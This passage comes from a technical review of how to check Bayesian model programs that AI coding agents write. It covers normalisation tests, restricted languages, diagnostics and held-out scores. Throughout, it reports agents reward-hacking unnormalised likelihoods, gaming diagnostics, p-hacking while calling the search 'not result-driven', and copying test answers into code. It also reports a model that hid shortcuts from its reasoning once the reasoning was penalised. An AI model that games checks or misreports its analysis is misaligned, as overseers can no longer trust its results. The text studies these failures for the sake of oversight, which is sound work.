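2. Use the two reported marginal likelihoods to compute the probability that the dataset came from the program under test.
3. Repeat this several hundred times, and check that about 80% of the datasets given a probability of 80% really did come from that program.

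If two models would otherwise score equally, a bonus of 2 nats raises the favoured model's probability from 50% to 88%, and a bonus of 10 nats raises it to 99.995%. When Modrák and colleagues added 2 to every log Bayes factor to imitate a wrong constant in one model, this check detected the error quickly. They prove that the check is equivalent to a form of SBC that tests the identity of the model. SBC can therefore detect a constant bonus, but only by comparing the program with another one, and only if the simulator leaves out the bonus, as PyMC's forward simulation does.

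A program that ignores the data passes this check if it always reports equal odds. SBC on parameters alone has the same weakness, and in both cases Modrák and colleagues needed the likelihood to detect such a program.

### A language in which the total is always one

All these tests run the untrusted program many times and produce an estimate. Karwowski and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, which is to restrict the language so that nobody can write an unnormalised program in it. Their language has three rules:

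- A program scores each observation exactly once, and can't use the observation's value before scoring it.
- Nothing else can add to the score, so there is no equivalent of `pm.Potential` or `target +=`.
- Every score comes from a proper distribution, one whose probabilities add up to one.

The first rule excludes double counting and leaked observations, the second excludes both kinds of bonus, and the third excludes custom densities whose total probability is not one. Once a program has scored an observation, it can use the value freely. For example, a model of the helpline could score Monday's calls and then use them to predict Tuesday's.

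The proof that every such program is normalised works by induction. It shows that the simplest steps each have a total of one, and that combining such parts gives a whole that also has a total of one.

1. Drawing a parameter from its prior involves no observations, and the prior's probabilities add up to one.
2. Scoring an observation y with a distribution D contributes D(y), and ∫ D(y) dy = 1 because D is proper. Scoring y twice would give ∫ D(y)² dy instead, and if D could depend on y, the integral could be anything.
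3. Suppose one part of the program scores y₁ and passes a value v to the next part, which scores y₂. Integrate over y₂ first. The second part has a total of one whatever v is, so only the first part's total remains, and that is also one.
4. Suppose the program picks one of two branches at random. Both branches must score the same observations, and each has a total of one. Their weighted average therefore has a total of one too.

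For two observations, the third step is

∫∫ Z(y₁, y₂) dy₂ dy₁ = ∫ Z₁(y₁) dy₁ = 1,

where Z₁ is the marginal likelihood of the first part alone.

With log M fixed at zero, the only way to raise a program's average score on fresh data is to bring its distribution closer to the true one. This guarantee doesn't cover data the agent has already seen, because the agent can type those values into the program as constants without breaking the rules.

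The theorem covers a small idealised language with exact real numbers and no recursion. Applying the rules to PyMC or Stan requires a separate checker, which may not enforce them perfectly.

### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

*SafePyMC* inspects a compiled PyMC model before any fitting. It rejects the model if it contains a `pm.Potential` term, if it uses a custom log density, or if its observations aren't connected to the supplied data. In tests by Karwowski and colleagues, it rejected all 20 exploits chosen from the highest-scoring programs and accepted an honest coin program. Among 37,339 valid programs from their training runs, it rejected all 116 that had received a positive reward, including the 22 that the numerical audit couldn't settle.

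The high-scoring exploits all relied on `pm.Potential`, so a text search for that name would probably have done about as well as SafePyMC. None of SafePyMC's three rules forbids scoring the same data twice or computing a parameter from the observations, so the double-counting and leaking programs would apparently pass. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that other exploits might need other checks. They also say that no such checker can be complete for PyMC, because Python code can alter almost any object while it runs.

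Stan's stricter syntax makes a stronger checker possible. *SafeStan* takes a list of the variables that count as observations and requires the program to score each one exactly once, with a built-in distribution, before using it for anything else. It forbids `target +=` and several other commands that can change the score. It also requires exactly one prior for every parameter. In Stan, a parameter with no stated prior and no limits gets a flat prior over all real numbers, which integrates to infinity. Two priors on the same parameter multiply, and the product usually doesn't integrate to 1.

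Stan already had an optional check for some of the same problems. Its *Pedantic mode* warns about parameters with no prior or more than one. But it only warns, and its warning about repeated scoring applies to parameters, so it wouldn't cover our double-counting program, which repeats an observation. Stan's *Parameters with multiple twiddles* (a twiddle is the `~` sign) explains that the mode looks for repeated statements and misses a single statement that runs repeatedly in a loop. SafeStan avoids that gap by not allowing programs to score observations or parameters inside loops.

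The third checker is a language model, GPT-5.2, which Karwowski and colleagues used to read each program and label it as honest, as likelihood hacking or as gaming the evaluation in some other way. It can detect exploits that no fixed rule describes, but it isn't guaranteed to catch them.

### Running the checkers during training

Karwowski and colleagues added two of these checkers to short training runs, so a program that failed lost its reward or received a penalty.

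| | SafeStan | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 12 | 12 |
| Programs written | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Programs penalised | 8 | 3 |
| Programs in the exact audit | 218 | 420 |
| Of those, not normalised | 0 | 0 |

In the SafeStan run, the language model wrote PyMC, software translated it into Stan, and a lightweight version of the checker analysed the result. Five of the eight penalties went to programs that mentioned `pm.Potential` only in a comment. The judge found five cases of likelihood hacking among the 9,203 programs that ran, but the experimenters penalised only the three to which it assigned at least 80% confidence.

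The exact audit, which enumerated every possible dataset, found no unnormalised programs among the 638 it sampled from runs with a checker. It found 11 among 961 from the six runs without one. If the checkers made no difference and the programs were independent, all 11 would fall in the unchecked group about 0.4% of the time. For SafeStan alone, the figure is about 10%, so finding none among its 218 programs is only weak evidence that it made a difference.

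It is also unclear how much the checkers changed what the language model learned. Only eight and three penalties gave it very little to learn from, and these runs may have produced few exploits to begin with. The published abstract states that SafeStan "suppresses LH under optimisation pressure". The main text claims only that the runs "establish integration and rejection behaviour", which is closer to what the figures support.

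### What the restrictions cost

Rules that exclude every unnormalised program also exclude many good ones. To estimate how many, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from public sources and had a language model try to rewrite each one for SafeStan. It left 315 unchanged and made only mechanical changes to another 406, such as replacing a loop with a single statement. These two groups make up 62% of the collection. The researchers checked the changes by running both versions of each model and comparing the results.

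The share ranged from 49% of the models in posteriordb to 88% of those in Michael Betancourt's case studies. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the language model may have missed some possible rewrites.

Improper priors, such as a flat prior over all real numbers, account for 164 of the remaining 442 models, and mixtures account for another 40. Many of the models with improper priors have a usable posterior, but none has a valid marginal likelihood, so a system that ranks models by marginal likelihood shouldn't accept them. Wide but proper priors would fix them. Stan programmers usually write mixtures with `target +=`. These are often properly normalised, and SafeStan could accept them if it had a built-in mixture command. Karwowski and colleagues project that 79.5% of the collection would fit with both changes.

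Many of the rest use legitimate likelihoods that Stan has no single command for, such as those for hidden Markov models and for survival models in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. An agent working in ecology or medicine might need such models often. Someone could add trusted commands for them one at a time, but an error in any of those commands would undermine the guarantee.

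The guarantee also does not cover the arithmetic. A number can overflow, and in most models the marginal likelihood is an estimate. Karwowski and colleagues warn that more flexible languages, which depend on approximate inference, would give an optimiser new ways to exploit failures of the inference algorithm. A normalised program could then receive an inflated score because the estimate is wrong.

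### Different checks for different faults

The table compares the two approaches in this section with the Bayesian workflow diagnostics on the six example programs. The restricted-language column assumes a checker that enforces all three rules.

| Program | Normalisation test | Restricted language | Workflow diagnostics that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong distribution | Passes | Accepts | Posterior predictive check on the variance; held-out score |
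| Poorly explored posterior | Passes | Accepts | R-hat, effective sample size, divergences; SBC |
| Double counting | Usually fails | Rejects | SBC |
| Constant bonus | Fails | Rejects | None of the standard checks |
| Parameter bonus | Fails | Rejects | SBC, if the simulator uses the stated prior; sometimes held-out data |
| Leaked observation | Fails | Rejects | SBC with an independent simulator; predictions made before the program sees the outcomes |

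A program that counts an observation twice can still pass the normalisation test, because its total can be right by accident. For one measurement, the total is within the tolerance when the noise level is between about 0.27 and 0.30, although the posterior is still too narrow. The restricted language rejects the program at any noise level because it forbids scoring an observation twice.

The first two rows matter most in ordinary use. *Calibration, Not Compilation* assumes that every program defines a normalised joint probability density over parameters and data. Typical planted errors, such as a Poisson distribution for over-dispersed counts or a missing predictor, leave the total probability at exactly one, so neither a normalisation test nor SafeStan would detect them. The workflow diagnostics, with the correct program as a reference, detected 93% of the errors that a programmer couldn't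 find from the code alone.

Reading the code can still help find some faults that leave the total probability at one, such as the link errors that the diagnostics mostly missed. SafeStan's rules allow a cut-off straight line to be used as a probability, because the result is a valid probability. But a human reviewer or a language model told what the program is for could notice the cut-off in the source without looking at any data.

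## What happens when agents are optimised to pass the checks

The detection rates in *Calibration, Not Compilation* come from programs that nobody had tuned to pass its checks. If an agent keeps going until the checks pass, a pass means less. How much less depends on how the system uses the results:

- **Filter:** the agent writes many programs, and the system discards those that fail.
- **Feedback:** the agent sees the results and revises its program in response.
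- **Training reward:** the results change the language model itself, which then writes passing programs more often.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing a check, the probability that at least one of 20 independent variants passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

| Chance that one variant passes | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
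| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes independent tries, and sometimes they really are independent. SBC with 100 simulations misses double counting roughly one time in ten. An agent that reran the test with 20 different random seeds would probably have a pass to report, without having changed the program at all. (Pooling the 20 runs would expose the error immediately, because together they contain 2,000 simulations.)

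Rerunning a PPC helps the agent much less. The helpline's Poisson model fails the variance check with any seed because the real data stay the same. To pass, the agent has to change the program, and the change that passes may also be the correct change to the model.

Retrying doesn't necessarily make the passing programs worse. Suppose half of an agent's programs are bad, and that bad programs pass 10% of the time and good ones 98%. About 9% of the programs that pass are bad, however many the agent writes. But most passing programs will be bad if the agent can hardly ever solve the problem. If only one program in a hundred is good, 91% of those that pass are bad. With enough tries, the agent will nearly always have a passing program to submit, when it should have reported that it failed.

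### RefineStat: diagnostics as a filter

RefineStat, which Kanda and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is close to a pure filter. When a program fails the checks, the system discards the program's likelihood or prior and has the language model write a new one. It stops once four programs have passed or after 100 rounds, then picks the one with the best leave-one-out score.

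A program needs to pass only five of the seven checks. If a bad program passed each check independently half the time, it would pass all seven with probability 0.8% and at least five with probability 23%. Real diagnostics tend to fail together, so the gap between these probabilities is probably smaller in practice. But one check is easy to pass because it only requires the leave-one-out score to be a finite number.

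The table shows leave-one-out scores for RefineStat with a small DeepSeek model, next to three alternatives. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Checks passed, of seven | RefineStat | Expert's program | BoxLM | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | 5 | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 |
| Dugong growth | 7 | 8.4 | 22.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine falcons | 6.5 | −114.3 | −112.6 | −173.1 | −133.3 |
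| Deaths after surgery | 7 | −46.5 | −39.7 | −38.0 | −38.7 |
| Simulated Gaussian process | 6.5 | −23.4 | −26.5 | – | −35.0 |

Kanda and colleagues conclude that RefineStat performs about as well as much larger language models, which is fair for three of the five datasets. On the other two, the only ones where it got full marks, it fell clearly short of the expert. For the dugongs (a kind of sea cow), the gap is 14 nats over 27 animals, or 0.52 nats each, more than three times the limit in *Calibration, Not Compilation*. A straight line through the 27 measurements scores about 8 or 9, so the programs probably fitted straight lines, although dugongs grow quickly when young and then level off. A straight-line model is very easy to sample, so it passes every sampler diagnostic.

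On the eight schools data, the score matched the expert's, but the fits had 102 divergences among 4,000 draws and a bulk effective sample size of 219. (The paper calls these figures means, but they are more likely medians, because an effective sample size can't average 219 over five or ten runs with the reported standard deviation of 2,176.) Programs from two other language models passed all seven checks on the same data but scored lower, at −31.5 and −31.8, so ranking by score would put the badly sampled programs first.

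In this case, the two permitted failures can hide whether the schools really differ. The draws may miss the small values of `tau`, and the leave-one-out score is too insensitive to `tau` to make up for the failed checks.

The filter can also let through a program with an impossible score. In a separate test with NumPyro, RefineStat's programs for the falcon data had an average score of −76 and passed an average of 6.7 of the seven checks, with an R-hat of 1.00 and no divergences. The data contain two counts, C and N, for each of 40 years. If C is the number of successful pairs out of N, it varies by about 4 each year by chance, so a valid model's expected score can't be higher than roughly −110. The expert's program scores close to that limit, but RefineStat's average is more than 30 nats above it.

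The most likely explanations are two faults in the paper's own example programs for this kind of data. One program uses C to compute the mean of its own distribution for C, which leaks the observation. Another predicts N instead of C, so its score is not meaningfully comparable with the others. Kanda and colleagues present both as examples of RefineStat exploring new structures. The standard deviation of the scores was 122, so probably only some of the runs went wrong in this way.

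### AutoStan: results as feedback

The agent in *AutoStan* is Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 56 lines of general instructions on Bayesian modelling. Each time it edits the Stan file, a script fits the program and shows the agent the sampler diagnostics and the loss, which is the negative of the average held-out log score. The instructions describe this loss as the only metric. The agent keeps or undoes each change, and stops after three revisions in a row without improvement or after 20 programs.

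| Dataset | Test observations | First program | Best program | True process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups, 8 observations each | 40 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.494 |
| 20 groups, 40 observations each | 200 | 1.404 | 1.401 | 1.404 |
| 15 groups with different slopes | 75 | 1.818 | 1.274 | 1.263 |
| Curve with outliers, small | 30 | 2.248 | 1.124 | 0.944 |
| Curve with outliers, large | 200 | 2.159 | 1.226 | 1.144 |
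| German football results | 99 | 1.566 | 1.543 | Unknown |

The large improvements are real, because they far exceed the chance differences between similar programs. Allowing each group its own slope cut the loss by 0.51. On the large dataset with outliers, a curved mean and a heavier-tailed distribution cut it by 0.84.

On the second dataset, the agent's first program beat the true process by 0.0003 before the agent had received any feedback, so that margin was luck. Four accepted revisions then lowered the loss by another 0.0022. Two of them gave each group its own noise level and made the noise heavy-tailed, although the true process has normal noise with the same level in every group.

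The agent tested one of these additions, heavy-tailed noise, by switching back to normal noise. The loss rose by 0.002, and the agent concluded that the heavy tails helped. This test would be good practice on new data, but the agent ran it on the same 200 observations that had suggested the heavy tails. If two equally good programs differ by 0.05 nats on a typical observation, their averages over 200 observations differ by about 0.0035 through chance, which is more than any of the four accepted improvements.

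On the dataset with different slopes, the agent added a bend at zero that the true process doesn't have. This lowered the loss by 0.010, or about 0.8 nats over the test set, so the test data favoured the bend by a factor of only about two. *AutoStan* attributes both the bend and the win over the true process to adaptation to the test set, and suggests cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time.

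The agent also rejected two more complicated versions of the bend, one with 15 divergences and the other with 282 divergences and an R-hat of 1.63. *AutoStan* takes this as a sign that the agent knows when to stop. But both versions also had a worse loss, so these rejections don't show whether the agent would reject a version with a better loss because of a warning.

### Did the agent fix the mixture or silence the warning?

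In the large dataset with outliers, about 6% of the training observations were 10 to 15 units too high or too low. In its eighth revision, the agent described the data as a mixture of ordinary observations and outliers, and estimated the spread of each. It then fixed the spread of the outliers at 10, which reduced the loss from 1.264 to 1.233. When it tried estimating that spread again with a different prior, R-hat rose to 1.52 and the loss to 1.353. The agent went back to a fixed spread of 10 and kept it.

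This can reasonably be called sound modelling. Supplying information that distinguishes the two parts of a mixture is a standard remedy for swapped labels. The value 10 was reasonable for these outliers, and the fitted model correctly estimated their share at about 6%. The warning was probably justified too. *AutoStan* attributes it to label swapping, but a pure swap leaves the predictions unchanged, and here they became much worse. Some chains had apparently settled on a poor description of the data.

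However, fixing the spread at 30 would probably have stopped the warning too. A fixed parameter has the same value in every chain, so a normal R-hat is little evidence that the value is right. The posterior also no longer includes uncertainty about how large the outliers are. The held-out score can't test the value directly, because the test set contains no outliers.

The evidence that the agent chose well therefore comes from the share of outliers and the better predictions for ordinary observations. A reviewer could learn more by refitting the program with values such as 7 and 15, or by estimating the spread while requiring outliers to vary more than ordinary observations. If the conclusions stayed the same, it wouldn't matter much why the agent had chosen 10.

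### Where each check pushes an agent

Each of the main checks has its own cheap way to pass, which follows from what it measures.

**Sampler diagnostics** are easier to pass when the posterior is simple or tightly constrained. In the coaching study, an agent could declare that `tau` is at least 0.5. This would remove the narrow neck where a step size of 1 is unstable, and with it most of the divergences. It would also rule out in advance the possibility that the schools hardly differ. The agent could also pass by dropping the differences between schools from the model.

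**PPCs** favour flexible models and overly wide predictions. Suppose an agent gives each of the helpline's 50 days its own rate:

```
for each day i:
    rate[i]  ~ exponential(mean = 10)
    calls[i] ~ poisson(rate[i])
```

The fitted rate for each day is close to that day's number of calls, so the simulated data resemble the real data. The program passes all four checks from the earlier example, including the variance check that the ordinary Poisson model failed. But none of the fitted rates apply to day 51 or any other new day, so the program uses only its prior and predicts an average of 10 calls, although the real average is 5.

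SBC favours any self-consistent model, because it never uses the real data. The easiest way to pass is to choose a model so simple that the inference can't go wrong. For example, a program that fixes the probability of heads at 0.5 has no parameters left to rank. An agent that also writes the simulator can change it to match the program, which is how the parameter bonus could pass.

**Held-out scores** favour programs that happen to suit the test set. Among 20 equally good programs, the best score exceeds the average by about 1.9 times the chance variation between them. In the *AutoStan* example, where that variation is 0.0035, the gap is about 0.007 nats per observation. The gap shrinks with a larger test set and grows slowly with more revisions.

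These are general statistical arguments, not observations of agents optimised to pass the checks. The strongest reply to them is that an agent has to pass all the checks at once, and a shortcut that passes one tends to fail another. The program with one rate per day passes the posterior predictive checks, but on new days it scores about 0.20 nats worse than the true process, which exceeds the 0.15 limit. A model simple enough to sample without trouble usually predicts badly when the real process is complicated, as in the dugong example.

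A mathematical result called Pinsker's inequality makes this reply more precise. If a normalised model's average score on fresh data is within ε nats of the true process, the probability it gives to any event differs from the true probability by at most

√(ε/2)

on average. For a gap of 0.01 nats, that is 7 percentage points. For the full 0.15 it is 27 points, so the limit has to be fairly strict before this guarantee is worth much. But a model that predicts badly can't keep a nearly perfect score on data that are really new.

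The reply is therefore convincing for predictions but much weaker for conclusions about parameters, as the lower limit on `tau` shows. A program with this limit samples cleanly, and it passes SBC because the simulator draws `tau` from the same restricted prior. Its predictions hardly change, because a `tau` of 0.5 adds only about 0.1% to the spread of results when the noise is 10. The program can therefore pass every check even if the schools don't differ at all. Only someone who reads the prior and knows what the study is about will notice that the program assumes that the schools differ.

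### Checks as a training reward

Using a check only to filter an agent's programs doesn't change the share of programs it writes that exploit the check from one try to the next, but training the agent to pass the check can increase that share. If each training step raised the odds of such a program by 20%, a share of 10% would grow to half after about 12 steps.

No published experiment appears to have used SBC or PPC results in a training reward, so we don't know how a language model would respond. The closest evidence from statistical modelling comes from Karwowski and colleagues, who used a marginal-likelihood reward and found that programs that weren't normalised scored highly.

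In less closely related work, Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A reward for clean diagnostics could have a similar effect, because it also penalises the warning directly. One important difference is that a model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still take it, whereas R-hat is computed from the draws, so to lower it the agent has to change the program or the way it runs the sampler. Some of those changes would be real repairs, as many were in the diagnostic feedback experiments in *Calibration, Not Compilation*.

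### Agents that search for a wanted result

Several studies from 2026 tested whether coding agents try different analyses until they get a result that someone wants. The studies used classical statistics, mostly regressions and p-values, but the situation is similar to Bayesian model building because the agent can try many analyses and has a reason to prefer some outcomes.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of a programme for job seekers that had no effect on anything. They gave each dataset to an agent and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". A valid test chosen in advance would give a significant result (a p-value of at most 0.05) about 5% of the time. The agents reported one far more often:

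| Agent | Significant findings |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The trials measured nine outcomes at two times each. If these 18 tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one being significant by chance alone. A 98% chance would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must have tried many more than the 18 basic comparisons, for instance by testing subgroups or using different sets of control variables.

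The analyses themselves were usually valid tests. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on new datasets without any effect, the programs gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time. The error came entirely from choosing the program after seeing the data. SBC cannot detect this error either, because it also tests one finished program on simulated data, regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

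The agents often knew that they had run many tests. Three of the four corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in their reports, typically counting more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings, depending on the agent, gave it in the opening.

### Measuring how much an agent selects

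Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a way to measure this selection, which uses the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its earlier work:

1. Draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each.
2. Sort the samples into those where the result looks at least as significant as the original and those where it doesn't.
3. Give samples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent with the same prompt, and record how often they choose the same analysis.

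If the original p-value is p, and the agent chooses the analysis again in a share a of the favourable samples and a share b of the others, the corrected p-value is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If an agent chooses the same analysis equally often in favourable samples and in others, its choice didn't depend on the result and the p-value stays the same. In one example, researchers asked GPT-6-Luna to find a compelling result about immigration and support for the welfare state. It tried six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest estimate, but described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". When the search was repeated, it chose the same analysis in 15.8% of the favourable samples and 6.4% of the others, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding remained significant, but the agent's choice had depended on the result, contrary to its description.

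On the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%, but it needed 640 repetitions per dataset. The corrected test also had only a 49% chance of detecting a real effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time. The correction relies on the agent selecting in much the same way on small samples as on the full data.

A similar procedure could work for Bayesian programs. A tester could rerun the agent on fresh samples and record how often it fixes a parameter or adds a bend only when this happens to improve the score. That would take a lot of computation if each run includes many fits.

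### Beliefs, instructions and newer models

It isn't clear how easily people can steer these searches. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents were given opposing beliefs about a question and told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same language model as *AutoStan*.

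In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew from round to round as they saw these and decided what to try next, and it grew again when they chose what to report. On immigration and welfare, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

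An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human experts judged a sample, and most of them accepted 31 of the 40 reports in it. A reviewer who sees only one reasonable analysis can't tell that the agent chose it from a hundred analyses.

Newer models may be harder to influence in this way. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also found that a stated belief changed two agents' methods, but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

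A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. The agent mostly left out the rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates, so recomputing its numbers alone would not have revealed the problem.

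An agent can also behave well on one task and badly on another. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 data from a well-known study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. It declined. It said it had already looked at about 30 results, and reporting the lowest p-value would exaggerate the strength of the evidence. The repeated runs showed no sign of selection. The same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the trials where nothing had any effect.

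## Who should write, run and interpret the checks

Gunsilius and colleagues drew the samples and reran the analyses themselves, so they could measure how much their agents selected. If the agents had supplied the reruns, they could have selected those too. Bayesian workflow diagnostics raise the same problem, because each has several parts that either the agent or someone else can control.

### The parts of a check

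| Part | What the agent can do if it controls this part | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tune the program to the test cases, or drop awkward rows | Someone else splits the data and keeps the test set out of reach |
| Simulator | Repeat the program's mistakes in the simulated data | Someone else writes the simulator from the task description |
| Test quantities | Pick summaries that the model has parameters to match | The tester draws up a list before the fit |
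| Inference engine | Start every chain at the same point, or rerun until R-hat looks fine | Fixed code chooses the seeds and starting points |
| Thresholds | Adopt the old R-hat limit of 1.1 after seeing a value of 1.07 | The tester sets the limits in advance |
| Report | Leave out failed checks and discarded programs | The software that runs the fits writes the log |

An honest agent can also undermine a check by making the same mistake twice. Suppose a task description gives the variance of an instrument's errors as 4, but the agent reads this as the standard deviation and uses it in both the program and the simulator. SBC then finds no problem, because it tests only whether the program and simulator agree. A tester who read the description correctly would simulate with a standard deviation of 2. The program's 90% intervals would then contain the true value 99.9% of the time (with a vague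 prior), which SBC would easily detect.

A held-out score has a similar weakness if the agent's program supplies the likelihood. *AutoStan* uses file permissions to hide the test data and the scoring script from the agent, which works as long as the agent's account can't change them. But the script still takes its log densities from the agent's program, so the score is only as sound as that program. One remedy is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *AutoStan* mentions as an alternative. It needs only simulated predictions:

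CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|,

where y is the real outcome, and x and x′ are values that the program simulated before receiving y. Lower is better, and the score can't fall below zero. A program can't improve it by reporting inflated densities, because the tester never asks for a density. The price is that CRPS penalises confident wrong predictions less severely than the log score does.

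An agent that has access to the answers may copy them. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had two coding agents minimise the same metric on Quran recitation data, in three runs each. Codex, using GPT-5.5, averaged 0.007, and Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, averaged 0.078. But Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 six-digit numbers, while Claude's contained none. These counts include both memorised answers and some legitimate constants.

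An agent that controls both the tests and the report can mislead readers even when it hides nothing. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code whether a behavioural dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent searched all pairwise correlations and group comparisons and reported the strongest, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities with a p-value of 0.019. Even ten unrelated variables make 45 pairs, and the smallest of 45 independent p-values averages about 0.02 by chance. The agent did disclose the search, and readers need that information to discount the result.

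### How current systems divide the work

Farhang and colleagues built AgentBayes, which uses separate agents to build and criticise models. The Interactor explores the data with code, makes plots and criticises the fitted programs. The Modeler reads the Interactor's written report, then writes and fits several new Stan programs. After the last round, the system selects the program with the highest leave-one-out score among those whose fits did not fail. The table gives these scores for five posteriordb datasets (higher is better).

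| Dataset | Expert's program | BoxLM | AgentBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | −30.70 | −30.89 | −30.51 |
| Dugong growth | 22.52 | 23.42 | 24.90 |
| Deaths after surgery | −40.29 | −38.97 | −38.49 |
| Peregrine falcons | −142.19 | −152.59 | −148.23 |
| Radon in houses | −17,020 | – | −16,286 |

(The RefineStat paper gives −112.6 for its expert's falcon program, so the two papers evidently used different reference programs.)

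Three of AgentBayes's four gains over the expert are between 0.2 and 2.4 nats. The Interactor had explored the same observations used to compute the scores, and the system then picked the best of many candidates. Gains this small could easily come from that selection, but the much larger radon gain could not.

The written critique also doesn't directly affect the final choice of program. It influences which programs the Modeler writes next, but the published rule would still select the leading program even if the Interactor found that the program's simulated data looked nothing like the real data.

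Even so, a critic with access to the data can be very useful. In the radon dataset, the column for the floor of the house normally runs from 0 to 3, but about 2% of its values are 9. The Interactor suspected that 9 was a code, not a floor. The expert's program had treated 9 as a number, so it applied nine times the effect of one floor to those records. The Interactor also noticed that uranium levels varied within 73 of 386 counties, although each county should have a single value. When Farhang and colleagues removed the Interactor, the system missed both problems and scored 286 nats lower.

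The agents dealt with the uranium problem by adding a separate term for variation within counties. Farhang and colleagues later traced the problem to the dataset's use of county names as identifiers, which merged counties in different states that share a name, such as Franklin County. This affected 28% of the observations. The extra term improved the model, but a person who knew the cause would have corrected the data.

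Sun and colleagues put more weight on the record. Their system, presented in January 2026 at LAFI, a workshop on languages for inference, delivers its trace of modelling decisions along with the final model. They report competitive predictions on posteriordb datasets. If such a trace is complete, a reviewer can use it to count the programs the agents tried. A log written by the software that runs each fit is better evidence of that number than a history the agent writes afterwards. *AutoStan*'s script logs every score automatically, but it stores the log in the folder where the agent writes its own report, so the agent could probably edit it.

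### A critic that proposes tests

Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, divided criticism itself between a language model and ordinary code:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a description of the dataset and the text of the program, but neither the data nor the predictions. It writes 24 test statistics as Python functions.
2. Code runs a posterior predictive check with each statistic.
3. Code adjusts the p-values for the number of tests, so that proposing more statistics doesn't produce more false alarms.
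4. A language model describes the significant discrepancies in words, for use in the next revision.

In one experiment, the program for an artificial radon dataset left out the floor of the house. Only 5 of 20 critiques were significant, and 4 of those pointed to the floor. A critic without the significance tests recommended generic extensions, which often led to programs that also included irrelevant columns.

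On real datasets from posteriordb, revisions based on these critiques beat the original program by more than two standard errors 82% of the time. Against a critic that only read the program, they won 53% of the time and lost 29%. Those percentages are consistent with 9 wins and 5 losses on 17 datasets, which is weak evidence that the tests found more than a careful reading of the code did.

The code in this arrangement guards against invented problems, because the p-value will usually filter out a pointless statistic that the language model proposes. But it can't catch problems the model misses. For example, no other part of the system will check the correlation between neighbouring days if the model doesn't propose it. The p-value that Li and colleagues define is also one-sided and flags a statistic only when the real value is too high, so a program whose simulated data vary too much would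 pass a check on the variance. Keeping the critic away from the data also led it to miss a problem in one case, where a program predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a later system that combines the same kind of critic with new experiments. Auto-Psych models human judgements, such as which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. In each round, the critic writes eight test statistics, and "theorist" agents see the significant ones and write new programs. The critic and theorists used the same language model within each domain, either Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

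A critic can add less when it uses the same language model as the agent it checks. Suppose a model cannot detect 10% of the errors it makes, and a fresh copy catches each of the others 80% of the time. One review leaves 28% of the errors and three reviews leave 11%, but no number of reviews gets below 10%. These figures are invented, but separate sessions with the same model did repeat the same coding errors in the survival analysis by Wu and colleagues. A critic based on a different model should help, although models trained on much the same text probably miss some of the same errors.

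Giving the builder and the critic the same goal could do more damage. If developers trained both together on the builder's final score, the critic would get a higher reward by proposing tests that are easy to pass. None of these systems is trained this way. A simple safeguard would still be for a person to choose a short list of statistics in advance and let the critic add to it but not remove anything.

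### The reusable hold-out

An agent that sees its held-out score after every revision gradually fits the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout that limits how much each answer reveals. The agent has full access to the training data but can reach the held-out data only through this procedure:

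1. The tester sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and adds random noise to T.
2. The agent submits a query, which is any function that gives each observation a value between 0 and 1. An example is whether the program predicted that observation correctly.
3. The procedure computes the average of this function on the training data and on the held-out data.
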